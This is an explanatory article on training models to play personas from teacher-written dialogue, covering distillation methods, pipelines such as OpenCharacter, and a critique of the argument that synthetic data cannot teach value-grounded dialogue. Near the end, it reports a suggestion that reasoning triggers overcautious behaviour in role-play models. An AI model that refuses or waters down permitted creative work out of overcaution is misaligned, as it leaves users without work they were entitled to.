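# Persona dialogue distilled from a stronger model when the teacher lacks the ability to be taught

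## How one model writes the conversations that train another

Persona distillation trains a language model to speak in character. A developer who wants a model to talk like a sea captain in a game, or like an assistant with a settled set of values, needs many example conversations of that character talking. People can write these, but often the developer has a second, usually stronger, language model write them and trains the first model on the result. The model that writes, rewrites or scores the dialogue is the teacher, the model that trains on it is the student, and the character is the persona. A persona can also be a user, since the human side of the chat has to be written too.

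Much of a persona is easy to put on paper, such as a name, a job or a way of talking. Values are harder because they can conflict. Marta, an invented piano teacher, is honest with her pupils and hates to discourage them. A pupil of fifty asks her, "Could I get into the conservatoire this spring?" If Marta cared only about honesty, she would answer, "No, you are ten years behind," and if she cared only about kindness, "Of course you could!" Instead she says, "Not this spring. The panel starts with études and yours aren't close. But nobody I teach plays the slow Schubert the way you do, so what do you want the place for?" The pupil admits to wanting a reason to practise, and Marta replies that she knows a string trio in need of a pianist. This is value-grounded dialogue, in which what a speaker says follows from that speaker's values, including where they conflict. Liu, Kumdam and colleagues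 (2026), in *Operation Veja*, use the term for a kind of writing that they think no current model can produce.

### Base models, assistant models and system prompts

Every language model starts out as a base model. Its developers train it only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, so it continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training for chat, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

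Models like Tülu are assistant models, which developers have trained further to be helpful and safe in conversation. From here on, "base model" means only a model without this further training. Nearly all teachers are assistant models, though the literature uses the terms loosely. Liu and colleagues, for example, write of "using a powerful base model to generate value-grounded dialogue", but the models they name, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are assistant models. The difference matters for personas because an assistant model already has a character from its training, while a base model has no settled one.

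An assistant model receives its text in labelled parts. The system prompt comes first and holds instructions that the user normally does not see. The user's messages and the model's own replies follow, each with its own label. The easiest way to give the model a persona is to write something like "You are Marta, a piano teacher" in the system prompt. In *Lecture 13*, Lambert rates prompting as surprisingly effective but unstable, and this instability is one reason to train a persona into the model instead. When researchers told models to break out of character, those with prompted personas did so easily, while those with trained personas kept showing their traits.

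### Training on examples and training on pairs

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer takes a prompt *x* (the system prompt and the conversation so far) and a reply *y*, and adjusts the student so that the reply becomes more probable. The quantity to minimise is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns to each token of the reply, given everything before it. Base models train on the same kind of sum. Here, though, only the reply counts: the developer masks the prompt, so that the student learns to talk like Marta and not like her pupil. The sum also treats every reply as a model answer. If the teacher wrote a poor line for Marta, training pushes the student towards the poor line.

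Preference training adds a way to mark a reply as worse. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, works on pairs of replies to one prompt. For the pupil's question about the conservatoire, the chosen reply $y_c$ could be Marta's "Not this spring" speech and the rejected reply $y_r$ could be "Of course you could!" The loss for the pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

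Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a frozen copy of the student from before this training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the student may drift from the copy. At the start both fractions equal 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with β at 0.1. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions, and Lambert notes that DPO tends to lower the probability of both replies, the rejected one by more. The ranking can come from a person or from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare dialogues.

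### Two meanings of "distillation"

In the older, technical sense, distillation means training a student to match its teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher has written "Not" and gives "this" a 70% chance of coming next and "yet" a 25% chance. The student trains on those probabilities and on the ones for every other token in the vocabulary. The loss at each position is $-\sum_k q(k)\log p(k)$, where *q* is the teacher's probability, *p* is the student's, and *k* ranges over all possible next tokens.

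In everyday use, "distillation" means training a weaker model on text that a stronger one wrote, which is supervised fine-tuning with a model as the author. The student sees only the words the teacher chose, without the probabilities the teacher gave to the alternatives. In the technical sense, distillation trains the student to match those probabilities. The two are mathematically related. Matching the teacher's probabilities over all possible replies would require a sum too large to compute, and training on one probable reply from the teacher roughly approximates it.

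Training a student to match a teacher's probabilities requires access to those probabilities, and usually a student that splits text into tokens the same way. This is why Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, sees the method working well within a single laboratory's family of models. Training on text has neither requirement, and most persona data is text. The training is off-policy when the teacher writes the text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes it, and the training signal is the probability the teacher assigns to each token the student chose.

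### The standard pipeline

A typical pipeline begins with a description of the persona, which may be one sentence or several pages. The developer then collects situations for the persona to respond to, which can be questions from real users, invented scenes, or messages from another model that plays the user. The teacher receives the description and a situation and writes the persona's replies, or sometimes both sides of the conversation. Some developers add a constitution, a written account of the values they want, to the teacher's prompt. A fixed rule or an LLM judge then filters the examples, and the student trains on those that remain.

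OpenCharacter, from January 2025, was an early case of this at large scale. Its descriptions came from Persona Hub, which Ge, Chan and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent built from public web text and described in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (2024). They showed a language model a passage and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. A guideline on injections for children gave a paediatric nurse. Some kinds of people appear less often in web text, so the team also asked who had a close relationship with each persona, which led from the nurse to a chronically ill child. They repeated this step six times. They then removed near-duplicates, first by wording and then by meaning, which left 1,015,863,523 personas. The first public release contained 200,000 of them, and the team added 370 million "expert" personas in February 2025.

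Most of these descriptions are a sentence or two about a person's work and interests. Ge and colleagues wanted them as a source of variety, not as portraits of what somebody cares about. A model will write different maths problems when given a chemist's description and a removal driver's. The first release reflected this purpose, with 50,000 maths problems and 50,000 logic problems but only 10,000 game characters.

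### OpenCharacter step by step

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also at Tencent, wanted a small model that could play any character a user might describe, including characters absent from its training. For *OpenCharacter*, they had GPT-4o expand about 20,000 personas into profiles with a name, age, gender, race, birthplace, appearance, general experience and personality. For example, "A writer who documents the impact and influence of the pioneer's work" became Eleanor Whitfield, 42, of Portland, Oregon, who wears rectangular glasses and has travelled for two decades. The profiles have no field for values, although the personality field may include some.

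For situations, Wang and colleagues took 102,084 questions from three collections made for training assistants: 1,074 from LIMA, 51,010 from Alpaca and 50,000 from Persona Hub. They assigned three random characters to each question, which gave about 306,000 question-answer pairs. Because the questions are requests that people put to an assistant, the student mostly learns from characters explaining things, in their own voices, to a stranger who wants information.

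The team tried two strategies for producing answers. In rewriting, the teacher recast an existing answer in the character's style. In generation, it received only the question and wrote a new answer. When the question was whether brain cells can migrate over long distances, the rewritten answer kept the original's facts and citations, including that brain cells do migrate. In the generated answer, the teacher stayed equally in character but claimed that neurons do not travel far and that only their extensions grow. The student still scored higher after training on generated answers. On a shortened benchmark, with the same teacher and questions, it scored 4.66 out of 5, compared with 4.37 after training on rewritten answers and 4.62 before either. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original answers in LIMA and Alpaca were already weak and that rewriting degraded them further.

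For the final version, Wang and colleagues used generation throughout, with LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct as the teacher. The students were the base and assistant versions of the much smaller LLaMA-3 8B. Each training example carried the persona and profile in its system prompt, and only the reply counted towards the loss. They describe no filtering of the teacher's output before training.

They tested the result on PersonaGym, a benchmark of 200 personas and 10,000 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The scores below run from 1 to 5, and "student" refers to the one that began as an assistant model.

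| Model | Expected action | Toxicity control | Linguistic habits | Persona consistency | Action justification | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training (LLaMA-3 8B Instruct) | 4.52 | 4.58 | 4.05 | 4.54 | 4.57 | 4.45 |
| Student after training (OpenCharacter) | 4.47 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.51 | 4.58 | 4.52 |
| Teacher (LLaMA-3 70B Instruct) | 4.59 | 4.59 | 4.33 | 4.72 | 4.64 | 4.58 |
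| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4.55 | 4.97 | 3.80 | 4.72 | 4.64 | 4.53 |

The student's mean score closed about half the gap to its teacher and matched that of a far larger commercial model of the time. Almost all of the gain came from linguistic habits, which rose by 0.22, and toxicity control, which rose by 0.20. Persona consistency and expected action fell slightly. Part of the toxicity gain may come from the system prompt rather than the training data, because the student's prompt included an instruction to be "helpful and harmless" while the comparison models used the benchmark's own prompt. The student most clearly picked up a manner of speaking from its teacher. None of the five measures assesses whether a character balanced two values, so the experiment doesn't address Marta's problem.

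Students of LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct scored higher than students of GPT-4o in three of four comparisons. LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct itself also scored higher than GPT-4o on the benchmark.

### What has followed

*Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) lists two newer public collections of about a million personas each, Nemotron-Personas-USA and PersonaGen-1M. But *DeepPersona* (2025) describes synthetic personas as often shallow and simplistic, and it offers a generator of fuller profiles.

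Pipelines have also moved from single questions to long conversations and added more checks. *DynSess* (2026) built a 50-turn dialogue for each of 2,000 personas. At every step, it drew two candidate teachers from five commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and it used a search guided by a reward score to assemble the conversation. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) produced 743,010 personas of users and about 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages. A model that had written none of the personas judged each one, and about 95% passed.

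Kuaishou GameMind Lab, part of a Chinese video company, describes a full commercial pipeline in its *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026). The lab wrote 25 characters for a game, 12 of them from the novel behind it, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play them while Qwen2.5-14B played ten styles of user. If no reply in a conversation displays a trait listed in the character's profile, the lab deletes the trait from that training example and leaves the dialogue unchanged, so that the student does not learn to ignore its instructions. The lab reports better character consistency with this filter than without it. As a side effect, when the teacher fails to act on a value, the filter removes that value from the example, and the student gets no sign that the profile ever included it.

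After supervised fine-tuning, the lab applied reinforcement learning, which trains the student to favour replies that earn a reward. A reply earned its reward only if it had the right format, kept its spoken part within 100 characters and didn't repeat earlier lines. These criteria didn't cover a character's motives, so whatever the student learned about them had to come from the dialogue that Claude wrote. The last stage was on-policy distillation, with the role-playing model as teacher and the original Qwen3-8B as student, to recover general skills such as tool use that the earlier stages had damaged.

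### Why developers prefer synthetic dialogue

Cost is the obvious reason to have a model write the conversations. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Those prices are for choosing between two replies, and paying a skilled writer to write a whole conversation presumably costs much more.

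Generating dialogue with a model is cheaper than paying people to write it, so the datasets can be much larger. CharacterGLM, an earlier Chinese project that paid crowdworkers, released 1,034 conversations with 250 characters. Wang and colleagues had roughly 80 times as many characters and could have added more. A student model that must play any character on request needs training examples from many contrasting characters, and Wang and colleagues judged it impractical to get that range from human writers alone.

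Developers also value the control this gives them over the conversations. Just before a simulated user's turn, Kuaishou's lab inserted an instruction for the user model to change the subject, make typing errors or ask about a detail in the character's past. When its first student model deteriorated after ten turns, the lab generated a new set of conversations of 5 to 25 turns, with about the same total amount of text, which human writers would have had to write from scratch.

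All of this assumes that the teacher can write the conversation the developer has in mind. Teachers can clearly reproduce a scholar's phrasing or a teenager's punctuation. But Liu and colleagues say they can't write value-grounded dialogue, and conclude that synthetic data cannot pass that skill on.

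## The argument that synthetic persona data is circular

Liu and colleagues wanted a faithful model of Makise Kurisu, a young neuroscientist in the Japanese visual novel *Steins;Gate* who is intensely curious about ideas and wary of people. No existing technique gave them both traits at once. Training on conversations in which a strong model writes Kurisu as both curious and guarded runs into what they call a "chicken-and-egg problem", because a developer needs good dialogue to train a model that can balance values, but needs such a model to write that dialogue.

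Their argument takes up two paragraphs of prose. As numbered premises, it runs as follows:

1. Believable dialogue requires a speaker to balance conflicting values.
2. No current model can do this. When a developer asks for a character who wants to share knowledge and also to stay guarded, the model over-commits to one side.
3. A student cannot rise above the text that its teacher wrote.
4. Skilled human writers can supply what is missing.

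The first three premises lead to a "recursive quality ceiling". If the teacher can only write a Kurisu who tells strangers everything or a Kurisu who snubs them, the student learns one of those. A developer who then uses the student to write the next dataset passes the fault on again. Adding the fourth premise leads to the conclusion that developers need people to write or curate the data.

The argument has two logical gaps. First, Liu and colleagues give no reasons for premise 3 and infer the ceiling directly from the teacher's failure. Second, human writers are necessary only if nothing else can supply the missing skill. That depends largely on what it means to lack a capacity. A teacher that balances two values once in twenty attempts still gives the developer something to train on, provided somebody can pick out the good attempt.

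As worded, premise 2 rules out such a teacher. Liu and colleagues write that a model will "inevitably over-align with one value" and that the task is at present "impossible". A single good conversation from a model would refute that. The weaker claim that models usually fail is easier to defend, but it doesn't establish a ceiling without further argument. The wording is already a little softer in the public abstract, where role-playing models "consistently struggle" to capture believable characters, than in the paper's own abstract, where they "consistently fail".

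### Values, Experiences, Judgments and Abilities

Premise 4 is narrower than it looks, because Liu and colleagues also criticize dialogue from novels, which skilled people wrote. They object that novelists leave most of a character's deliberation unsaid and put childhoods and other formative events into narration. The dialogue therefore gives a student model the lines without the reasons for them, and the student never learns to let a backstory affect what a character says.

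They also object to bare lists of values. If a profile describes a character as "open with strangers", the model often has that character state every thought bluntly, even when the situation calls for tact. They think looking up a character's views in a database works no better, because a person's views on marriage or monetary policy depend on each other and on who is asking, and nobody could write down all the combinations.

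In the proposed VEJA framework, a writer grounds dialogue in a character's values, experiences, judgments and abilities. Values are the motives behind what a character does, such as the ambition of someone who wants more time because there is so much left to do. Experiences are past events, such as a childhood snake bite that explains an adult's fear of snakes. Judgments are opinions, such as the view that marriage is an outdated institution. Abilities are skills, which also shape a character's interests, so someone who can design circuit boards pays attention when the talk turns to hardware. Experiences form values, the two together produce judgments, and abilities give the character a means of expressing them. The framework draws partly on the work of Konstantin Stanislavski, the Russian director who taught actors to work from a character's objectives and past.

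Marta, the piano teacher, could have this profile. At nineteen she failed an audition after her own teacher had assured her that she was ready (experience). She has been honest with pupils ever since (value), thinks flattery is cruel (judgment), and can hear within a minute how far an étude is from audition standard (ability). A writer can tell from this profile why Marta says "Not this spring", but not how she would be kind. None of the four headings covers which value gives way when two conflict, or how one reply might serve both. The writer still has to do that balancing, which is the skill in dispute.

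### The pilot study

To illustrate the argument, Liu and colleagues compared model-written and human-written conversations with Kurisu that followed the same ten-day story timeline. For the synthetic set, they defined 20 users and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write conversations between Kurisu and each user to suit the day and context. For the human set, they gave 15 writers the timeline and a detailed VEJA profile of Kurisu, and each writer imagined a conversation with her.

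Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family, acted as judge. In each of 100 comparisons, it received one randomly drawn conversation from each set, in shuffled order and without being told who wrote which. Its task was to pick the dialogue that was more in character, consistent and believable, given a prompt describing Kurisu as "brilliant, intellectually curious, but socially guarded". It picked the human text 43 times and the synthetic text 28 times, with 29 ties.

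Liu and colleagues call this a "significant win rate" once the ties are out, but they report no statistical test. Without the ties, the human share is 43 of 71, or 61%. A sign test gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=43}^{71}\binom{71}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{71} \approx 0.10$$

The result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, so it shouldn't be called significant; 45 wins out of 71 would have passed. The 95% confidence interval for the human share runs from about 49% to 71%, which is compatible with both no preference and a strong one.

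The printed prompt allows the judge to answer only "A" or "B", and Liu and colleagues don't explain how 29 comparisons ended in ties. Perhaps they ran each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties, which would be reasonable, but they don't describe doing so. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the human share drops to 57.5%.

A sign test also assumes that the comparisons are independent, and these probably weren't. If each writer contributed one conversation, each human conversation appeared in nearly seven comparisons on average, so one unusually good or bad conversation could affect several verdicts. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple once they account for repeated sampling of the same item. The correction here might be much smaller, but it would most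 likely weaken the result further.

The choice of judge could have biased the result in either direction. If Gemini 2.5 Flash favours the style of its own model family, that preference helped the synthetic set, and the human set's true lead is larger than 61%. A judge from another company might also have disagreed, as the preregistered study *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) warns for comparisons of this kind.

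### What the pilot compared

Liu and colleagues print three of the judge's explanations. In one, the synthetic conversation lost because Kurisu is not known to speak Chinese, and in another because it placed her in a sexually aggressive scene. Both are bad mistakes, but neither is a failure to balance two values, and a simple filter might have caught them.

In the third explanation, the synthetic conversation won. The judge praised Kurisu's "intellectual curiosity" and her "guarded but subtly appreciative responses", and faulted the human text for digressing about the user's friends and job. The judge therefore credited Gemini 2.5 Pro with the mixture of curiosity and reserve that premise 2 rules out. One verdict is weak evidence, and the judge may have been repeating the description of Kurisu in its prompt. In the Chinese example, it praised the winning human text in similar terms, for "intellectual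 curiosity masked by cynicism" and suspicion of strangers, so by its account both the human writers and Gemini could produce the mixture.

The two sets differed in more than who wrote them. The writers had the VEJA profile, while Liu and colleagues mention only the timeline and the users as Gemini's input. The writers spoke to Kurisu as themselves, while Gemini had to invent the user's side too. Any of these differences could explain a lead of 15 wins.

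Liu and colleagues concede part of this. They "acknowledge that this introduces a human-vs-machine confound" but reply that current models cannot generate this level of quality in any case. That reply repeats premise 2, so it can't defend a comparison that was meant to illustrate premise 2. Later they "completely agree" that human authorship could explain the result, but answer that the framework was "the essential tool that enabled the human writers" to be so consistent. If that is right, Gemini might have improved with the same profile, and the case for human writers would be weaker. Comparing conversations written by people and by a model, each with and without the profile, would separate the explanations.

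They list other limits too. The dataset is small and covers one type of character, and the manual curation was slow and may not scale. They didn't have time to test the four parts of the framework separately. They also find it "somewhat ironic" to criticise synthetic data while relying on a language model as judge. They present the pilot as a proof of concept "rather than a definitive comparative analysis". That is a fair description, although their conclusion again calls the VEJA data "significantly higher in quality".

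The most serious omission for the overall argument is that the pilot did not train a student model. It only compares two sets of text, so it cannot show whether a model would learn to balance values from the human set, or whether training on the synthetic set would limit how well a model could learn this.

### Evidence for and against each premise

Premise 1 is about what makes dialogue believable, so the natural test is to show readers pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the character balances two values. Liu and colleagues didn't run this test and rely instead on the observation that people constantly trade politeness against efficiency or curiosity against practicality. Psychology supports at least the claim that such conflicts are common. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) starts from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic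 values, which researchers have tested in 82 countries. The theory arranges ten values in a circle, with opposed values facing each other, and the study derives twelve conflicting pairs from it. Kurisu's curiosity and guardedness would fall roughly under self-direction and security, which is one of the twelve pairs. Marta's honesty and kindness both belong to benevolence, so the list misses some ordinary conflicts.

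It is less clear whether readers care if a character balances values. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025), 38 people rated replies in a negotiation exercise. Ratings of overall quality correlated most strongly with how interesting a reply was (0.66), followed by how well it fitted the context (0.57) and how natural it sounded (0.50). A character who balances values might well score higher on all three, but the study did not measure values.

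The right test of premise 2 is to give several current models a character with two conflicting values, in a situation where one reply could serve both, and look at many attempts from each model. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. It contains 23,871 dilemmas in which a character's role conflicts with conventional morality. For example, a trade compliance officer has to decide whether to report a minor breach when the report could delay an urgent shipment. Seventeen models chose one of two options and justified the choice, and an LLM judge sorted the answers by which side prevailed and whether the model had weighed the other side.

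Twelve of the 17 models chose the conventional side more often than the role's. This fits the complaint that models over-commit, but more specifically, they lean towards good behaviour rather than towards whichever value comes first. The models also varied widely in how often they considered both sides. GPT-5-mini did so in 88% of its answers and DeepSeek-V3 in only 19%. When Lai and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on answers that favoured the role, the models' choices shifted towards the role, so training could change at least part of the lean.

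However, the benchmark leaves out Marta's kind of answer. Human checkers removed any dilemma whose two values were easy to reconcile, and every model had to pick a side. Even a model that weighed both values carefully could not write a reply that honoured both.

*HumanLLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against premise 2. It uses scenarios in which a character has two to five psychological patterns that reinforce, restrain or oppose each other, with a checklist of how the combination should show. For instance, an assertive character who also feels watched should sound confident while worrying about the audience. GPT-5-mini judged the results on a scale from −100 to 100. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model than the one in the Kurisu pilot, received 85, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received 80 and GPT-5 received only 43. On 100 of the scenarios, the judge's scores correlated at 0.88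 with those of three human experts.

Traits and biases are not values, and a character can feel torn without showing it in what they say. Even so, a model that "inevitably" collapsed to one side of a character could hardly score 85 on this test. GPT-5's low score suggests that premise 2 may be true of some teachers and false of others. Whether it is true may also depend on the model's size. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey respondents with unusual combinations of views, such as a climate activist who supports nuclear power. With only the person's backstory in the prompt, the models predicted about 28% of answers correctly and often fell back on the stereotype. Extra training raised this to around 39%. However, models this small are rarely used as teachers, and the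 test measured survey answers rather than dialogue.

Testing premise 3 requires comparing a trained student with its teacher on the same test. Wang and colleagues provide one such comparison in *HumanLLM*, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training conversations. After training on a mixture in which these conversations made up 40% of the examples, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B improved from 54 to 70 on the test of interacting patterns, still below Claude's 80. A ceiling set by the teacher would produce this result, but so would the student's much smaller size. A student that beat its teacher at balancing values would refute the premise, while finding that students of very different sizes all stopped just short of the same teacher would support it.

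Testing premise 4 would require training identical students on equal amounts of human and synthetic dialogue, written from the same profiles, and comparing the students. Most existing evidence compares the text instead. In the negotiation exercise, the reply from a fine-tuned Llama 3 won less than half the votes against a human script in 20 of 23 turns, and its ratings fell as the conversation went on. However, Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall quality when they averaged the ratings over all turns. *Echo-N1* (2025), which describes an AI companion, added human-written conversations to the training data on the view that synthetic ones missed "authentic human nuance". People then edited both kinds, and the human ones contained typing errors and verbal tics.

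Human authorship doesn't guarantee a better student. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B without the Claude conversations, on a mixture of general instruction data and dialogue from novels, and its score on interacting patterns fell from 54 to 31. The instruction data may have caused the drop, since they didn't test the novels separately. But the result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' warning about literary dialogue, and it counts somewhat against the idea that a student needs human text most.

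Other studies suggest that people could supply the missing skill without writing the whole dataset. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) reports that model-written talk between parents and children is too wordy and too grammatical, but that a 4-billion-parameter model came much closer to real speech after moderate training on real transcripts, and closer than a far larger model that was only prompted. *Fabula* (2026) describes a similar result for fiction, in which models fine-tuned on particular authors imitated their styles in short prose well enough to succeed in blind tests with expert judges. If value-grounded dialogue works the same way, a developer could pay writers for a small set of dialogues, train the teacher on them, and have the teacher write the rest.

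## What it means for a teacher to lack a capacity

Liu and colleagues explain GPT-4's failure by saying that "the generator itself lacks that capacity". For a teacher model, that phrase covers at least five conditions, which affect the student model differently. A piano examiner might say the same of a candidate who has never seen the score, one whose hands can't manage it, and one who plays it well only when alone, though each needs different help.

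### Five kinds of missing capacity

Let $p(G \mid x, c)$ be the probability that a teacher's reply to a situation *x* falls in the set *G* of good replies, given the developer's prompt *c*. For Marta, *x* is the pupil's question about the conservatoire, and *G* contains the replies that are both honest and kind. The prompt can include a profile, instructions, sample scenes or the teacher's own earlier drafts, but not the reply itself, since any model could then pass by copying it.

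A teacher lacks knowledge when *p* is low because it is missing a fact, and *p* rises once the developer adds that fact to *c*. A teacher that doesn't know what conservatoire panels listen for will have Marta give wrong advice, and the student model will learn to repeat it as confidently as she does. The developer can fix this by adding a line to the profile about what panels listen for.

Missing skill means that *p* stays close to zero for every permitted *c*. The teacher knows the panel's standards and Marta's history, yet writes either a brush-off or flattery no matter how it is instructed. Liu and colleagues' claim that the task is "impossible" depends on this meaning. Missing skill is also the worst case for the student, because the training set contains no balanced reply for a filter to select.

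A suppressed skill is one that the model had before some part of its later training, or would have had without it. Suppose a developer trained an assistant to encourage its users, which made it unlikely to write a discouraging reply such as "Not this spring". A student trained on its dialogue would learn the same habit. But the developer could use an earlier version of the teacher, or undo the habit with a little further training.

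A context-dependent skill appears under some prompts but not the obvious one. The teacher may write Marta well only after it has read about her failed audition or listed what she wants from the conversation. The student can train directly on the good replies, with or without the prompt that produced them.

Missing variety is a fault of the whole set, so a reader who checks the examples one at a time will not notice it. *p* is high for every situation, but the good replies resemble each other far more than replies from real people would. If the teacher model is asked to play fifty piano teachers, each may pass inspection while all fifty soften bad news by praising the pupil's Schubert. The student model then learns only one way to be kind.

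### Tests that tell them apart

A developer can try a better prompt, draw many samples, run the teacher's base model, or fine-tune the teacher on a few hundred examples. The table lists the expected result of each.

| Condition | Better prompt | Many samples | Base model | Light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Works if it includes the fact | Lucky guesses only | Usually the same gap | Repairs only the facts in the examples |
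| Missing skill | No effect | No successes | Fails too | No gain on new characters |
| Suppressed skill | Small or unstable effect | Occasional successes | Does better | Large gain, also on new characters |
| Context-dependent skill | Works | Occasional successes | No better without the context | Skill appears without the context |
| Missing variety | Widens the range if each prompt differs | Good replies, too alike | May be more varied | Varied examples widen the range |

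Sampling is the easiest of these tests to run, but people often stop too early. A teacher with a 5% success rate has a 36% chance of failing twenty times in a row and a 0.6% chance of failing a hundred times in a row. Even a hundred straight failures only show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 3%. Liu and colleagues don't report the number of attempts for GPT-4.

The base model also needs a fair test. A page of script to continue, with two or three of Marta's earlier exchanges, is a better test than the prompt "You are Marta".

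Improvement after fine-tuning is the hardest result to interpret, because training can teach a new skill or uncover one the model already had. The training examples help to tell which happened. If a model trained on openly brutal villains then writes better secret schemers, the training probably removed a reluctance, since the examples contained no scheming to copy.

### A timid novelist and a guarded scientist

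A novelist who has never contradicted anyone might write about a fearless ship's captain. In the first draft, the captain apologises before refusing an order. The novelist sees that this is wrong and cuts the apology, but in the next draft the captain explains herself for half a page. By the ninth draft, the captain says "No" and goes back to her charts.

The novelist would fail if an interviewer asked her to answer questions on the spot as the captain. She succeeds at her desk because she has her drafts and time to reread them, so her skill depends on having both. She doesn't need to be brave, only to recognise timidity on the page. Readers see the ninth draft, and a student model would see the same text.

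In most role-play benchmarks, the model speaks as the character in a single pass. A teacher that writes training data can revise its drafts. A model with a low benchmark score might therefore still produce good dialogue through revision, and premise 2 is about the finished dialogue.

Kurisu, the guarded but curious neuroscientist, is harder to diagnose. If a stranger at a conference asks what she is working on, she could reply, "Memory. The rest you can read when it's published. But you asked about storage before recall, and hardly anyone does. Why?" She gives away almost nothing about herself or her work but is openly interested in the stranger's question, rather than being halfway between open and reserved about everything.

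If the teacher has Kurisu speak Chinese, as it did in the pilot study, it lacks a fact. If it has her explain her unpublished results to the stranger, the cause is less clear. Assistant training rewards full answers and may have suppressed her reserve. The prompt may have listed her traits without indicating how far she trusts this person. Or the teacher may be unable to write her at all. If twenty conversations all open with a snub and end with a grudging compliment, the set lacks variety even if each conversation is good.

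Researchers who simulate therapy patients have met the same problem, because patients are often guarded. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) identifies oversharing and too little diversity as the most common faults. *PatientAct* (2026) describes simulated clients who disclose too readily and resolve their core issues within one session. To fix this, it chooses the client's emotional reaction, then a behaviour that suits the current level of trust, and then writes the line. Experts and LLM judges found the results more realistic than those of earlier simulators, which suggests that the model already had the skill and needed the right context.

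Other remedies take the decision away from the model. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) reports that a client's disclosures are hard to control when the model sees the whole profile from the start. Its system hides the client's motives from the model and releases them turn by turn, so the model can't reveal them early. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a judgmental remark sets the character back one stage of trust, and the character uses one of six forms of evasion to avoid the topic that was about to come up. In these systems, a program supplies part of the judgement that Liu and colleagues want from the model. That may not matter to a developer who only needs the finished dialogue.

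### Moral RolePlay

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can play bad people. Its benchmark, Moral RolePlay, uses scenes from novels, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned each character one of four moral levels. Paragons are virtuous and altruistic, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but may use doubtful methods. Egoists put their own interests first and manipulate people without necessarily wishing them harm. Villains, such as Joffrey in *Game of Thrones*, try to hurt others. Because villains made up only 2.6% of the full collection's 54,591 portrayals, the team drew a balanced test set of 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 at each level.

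Each model received a profile, a scene and the instruction to perform as an expert actor, with no examples and no training. An LLM judge then listed every inconsistency with the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score is

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where *D* is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the largest of them, and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with ten turns and two inconsistencies, rated 3 and 2, gets 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 1.5 = 3.7. The last term compensates long dialogues for their extra chances to go wrong. It is not small: three additional turns are worth 0.45 points, so comparisons between levels depend on heroes and villains speaking about equally often.

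| | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Hybrid models, reasoning off | 3.23 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
| Hybrid models, reasoning on | 3.23 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.57 |

The mean falls most, by 0.43 points, between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. It falls by only 0.09 between egoists and villains, so the models had more trouble with selfishness than with the further step to malice.

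Seven of the models can answer with or without reasoning first. Reasoning made no difference for paragons and slightly lowered the other scores. Yi and colleagues suggest that reasoning may activate overcautious behaviour. The point of view a model reasons from may also matter. A model that analyses a liar as a therapist would is likely to write a liar with too much self-knowledge. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) grades a model's reasoning on whether it keeps the character's prejudices and blind spots and works out what the character would express or hide.

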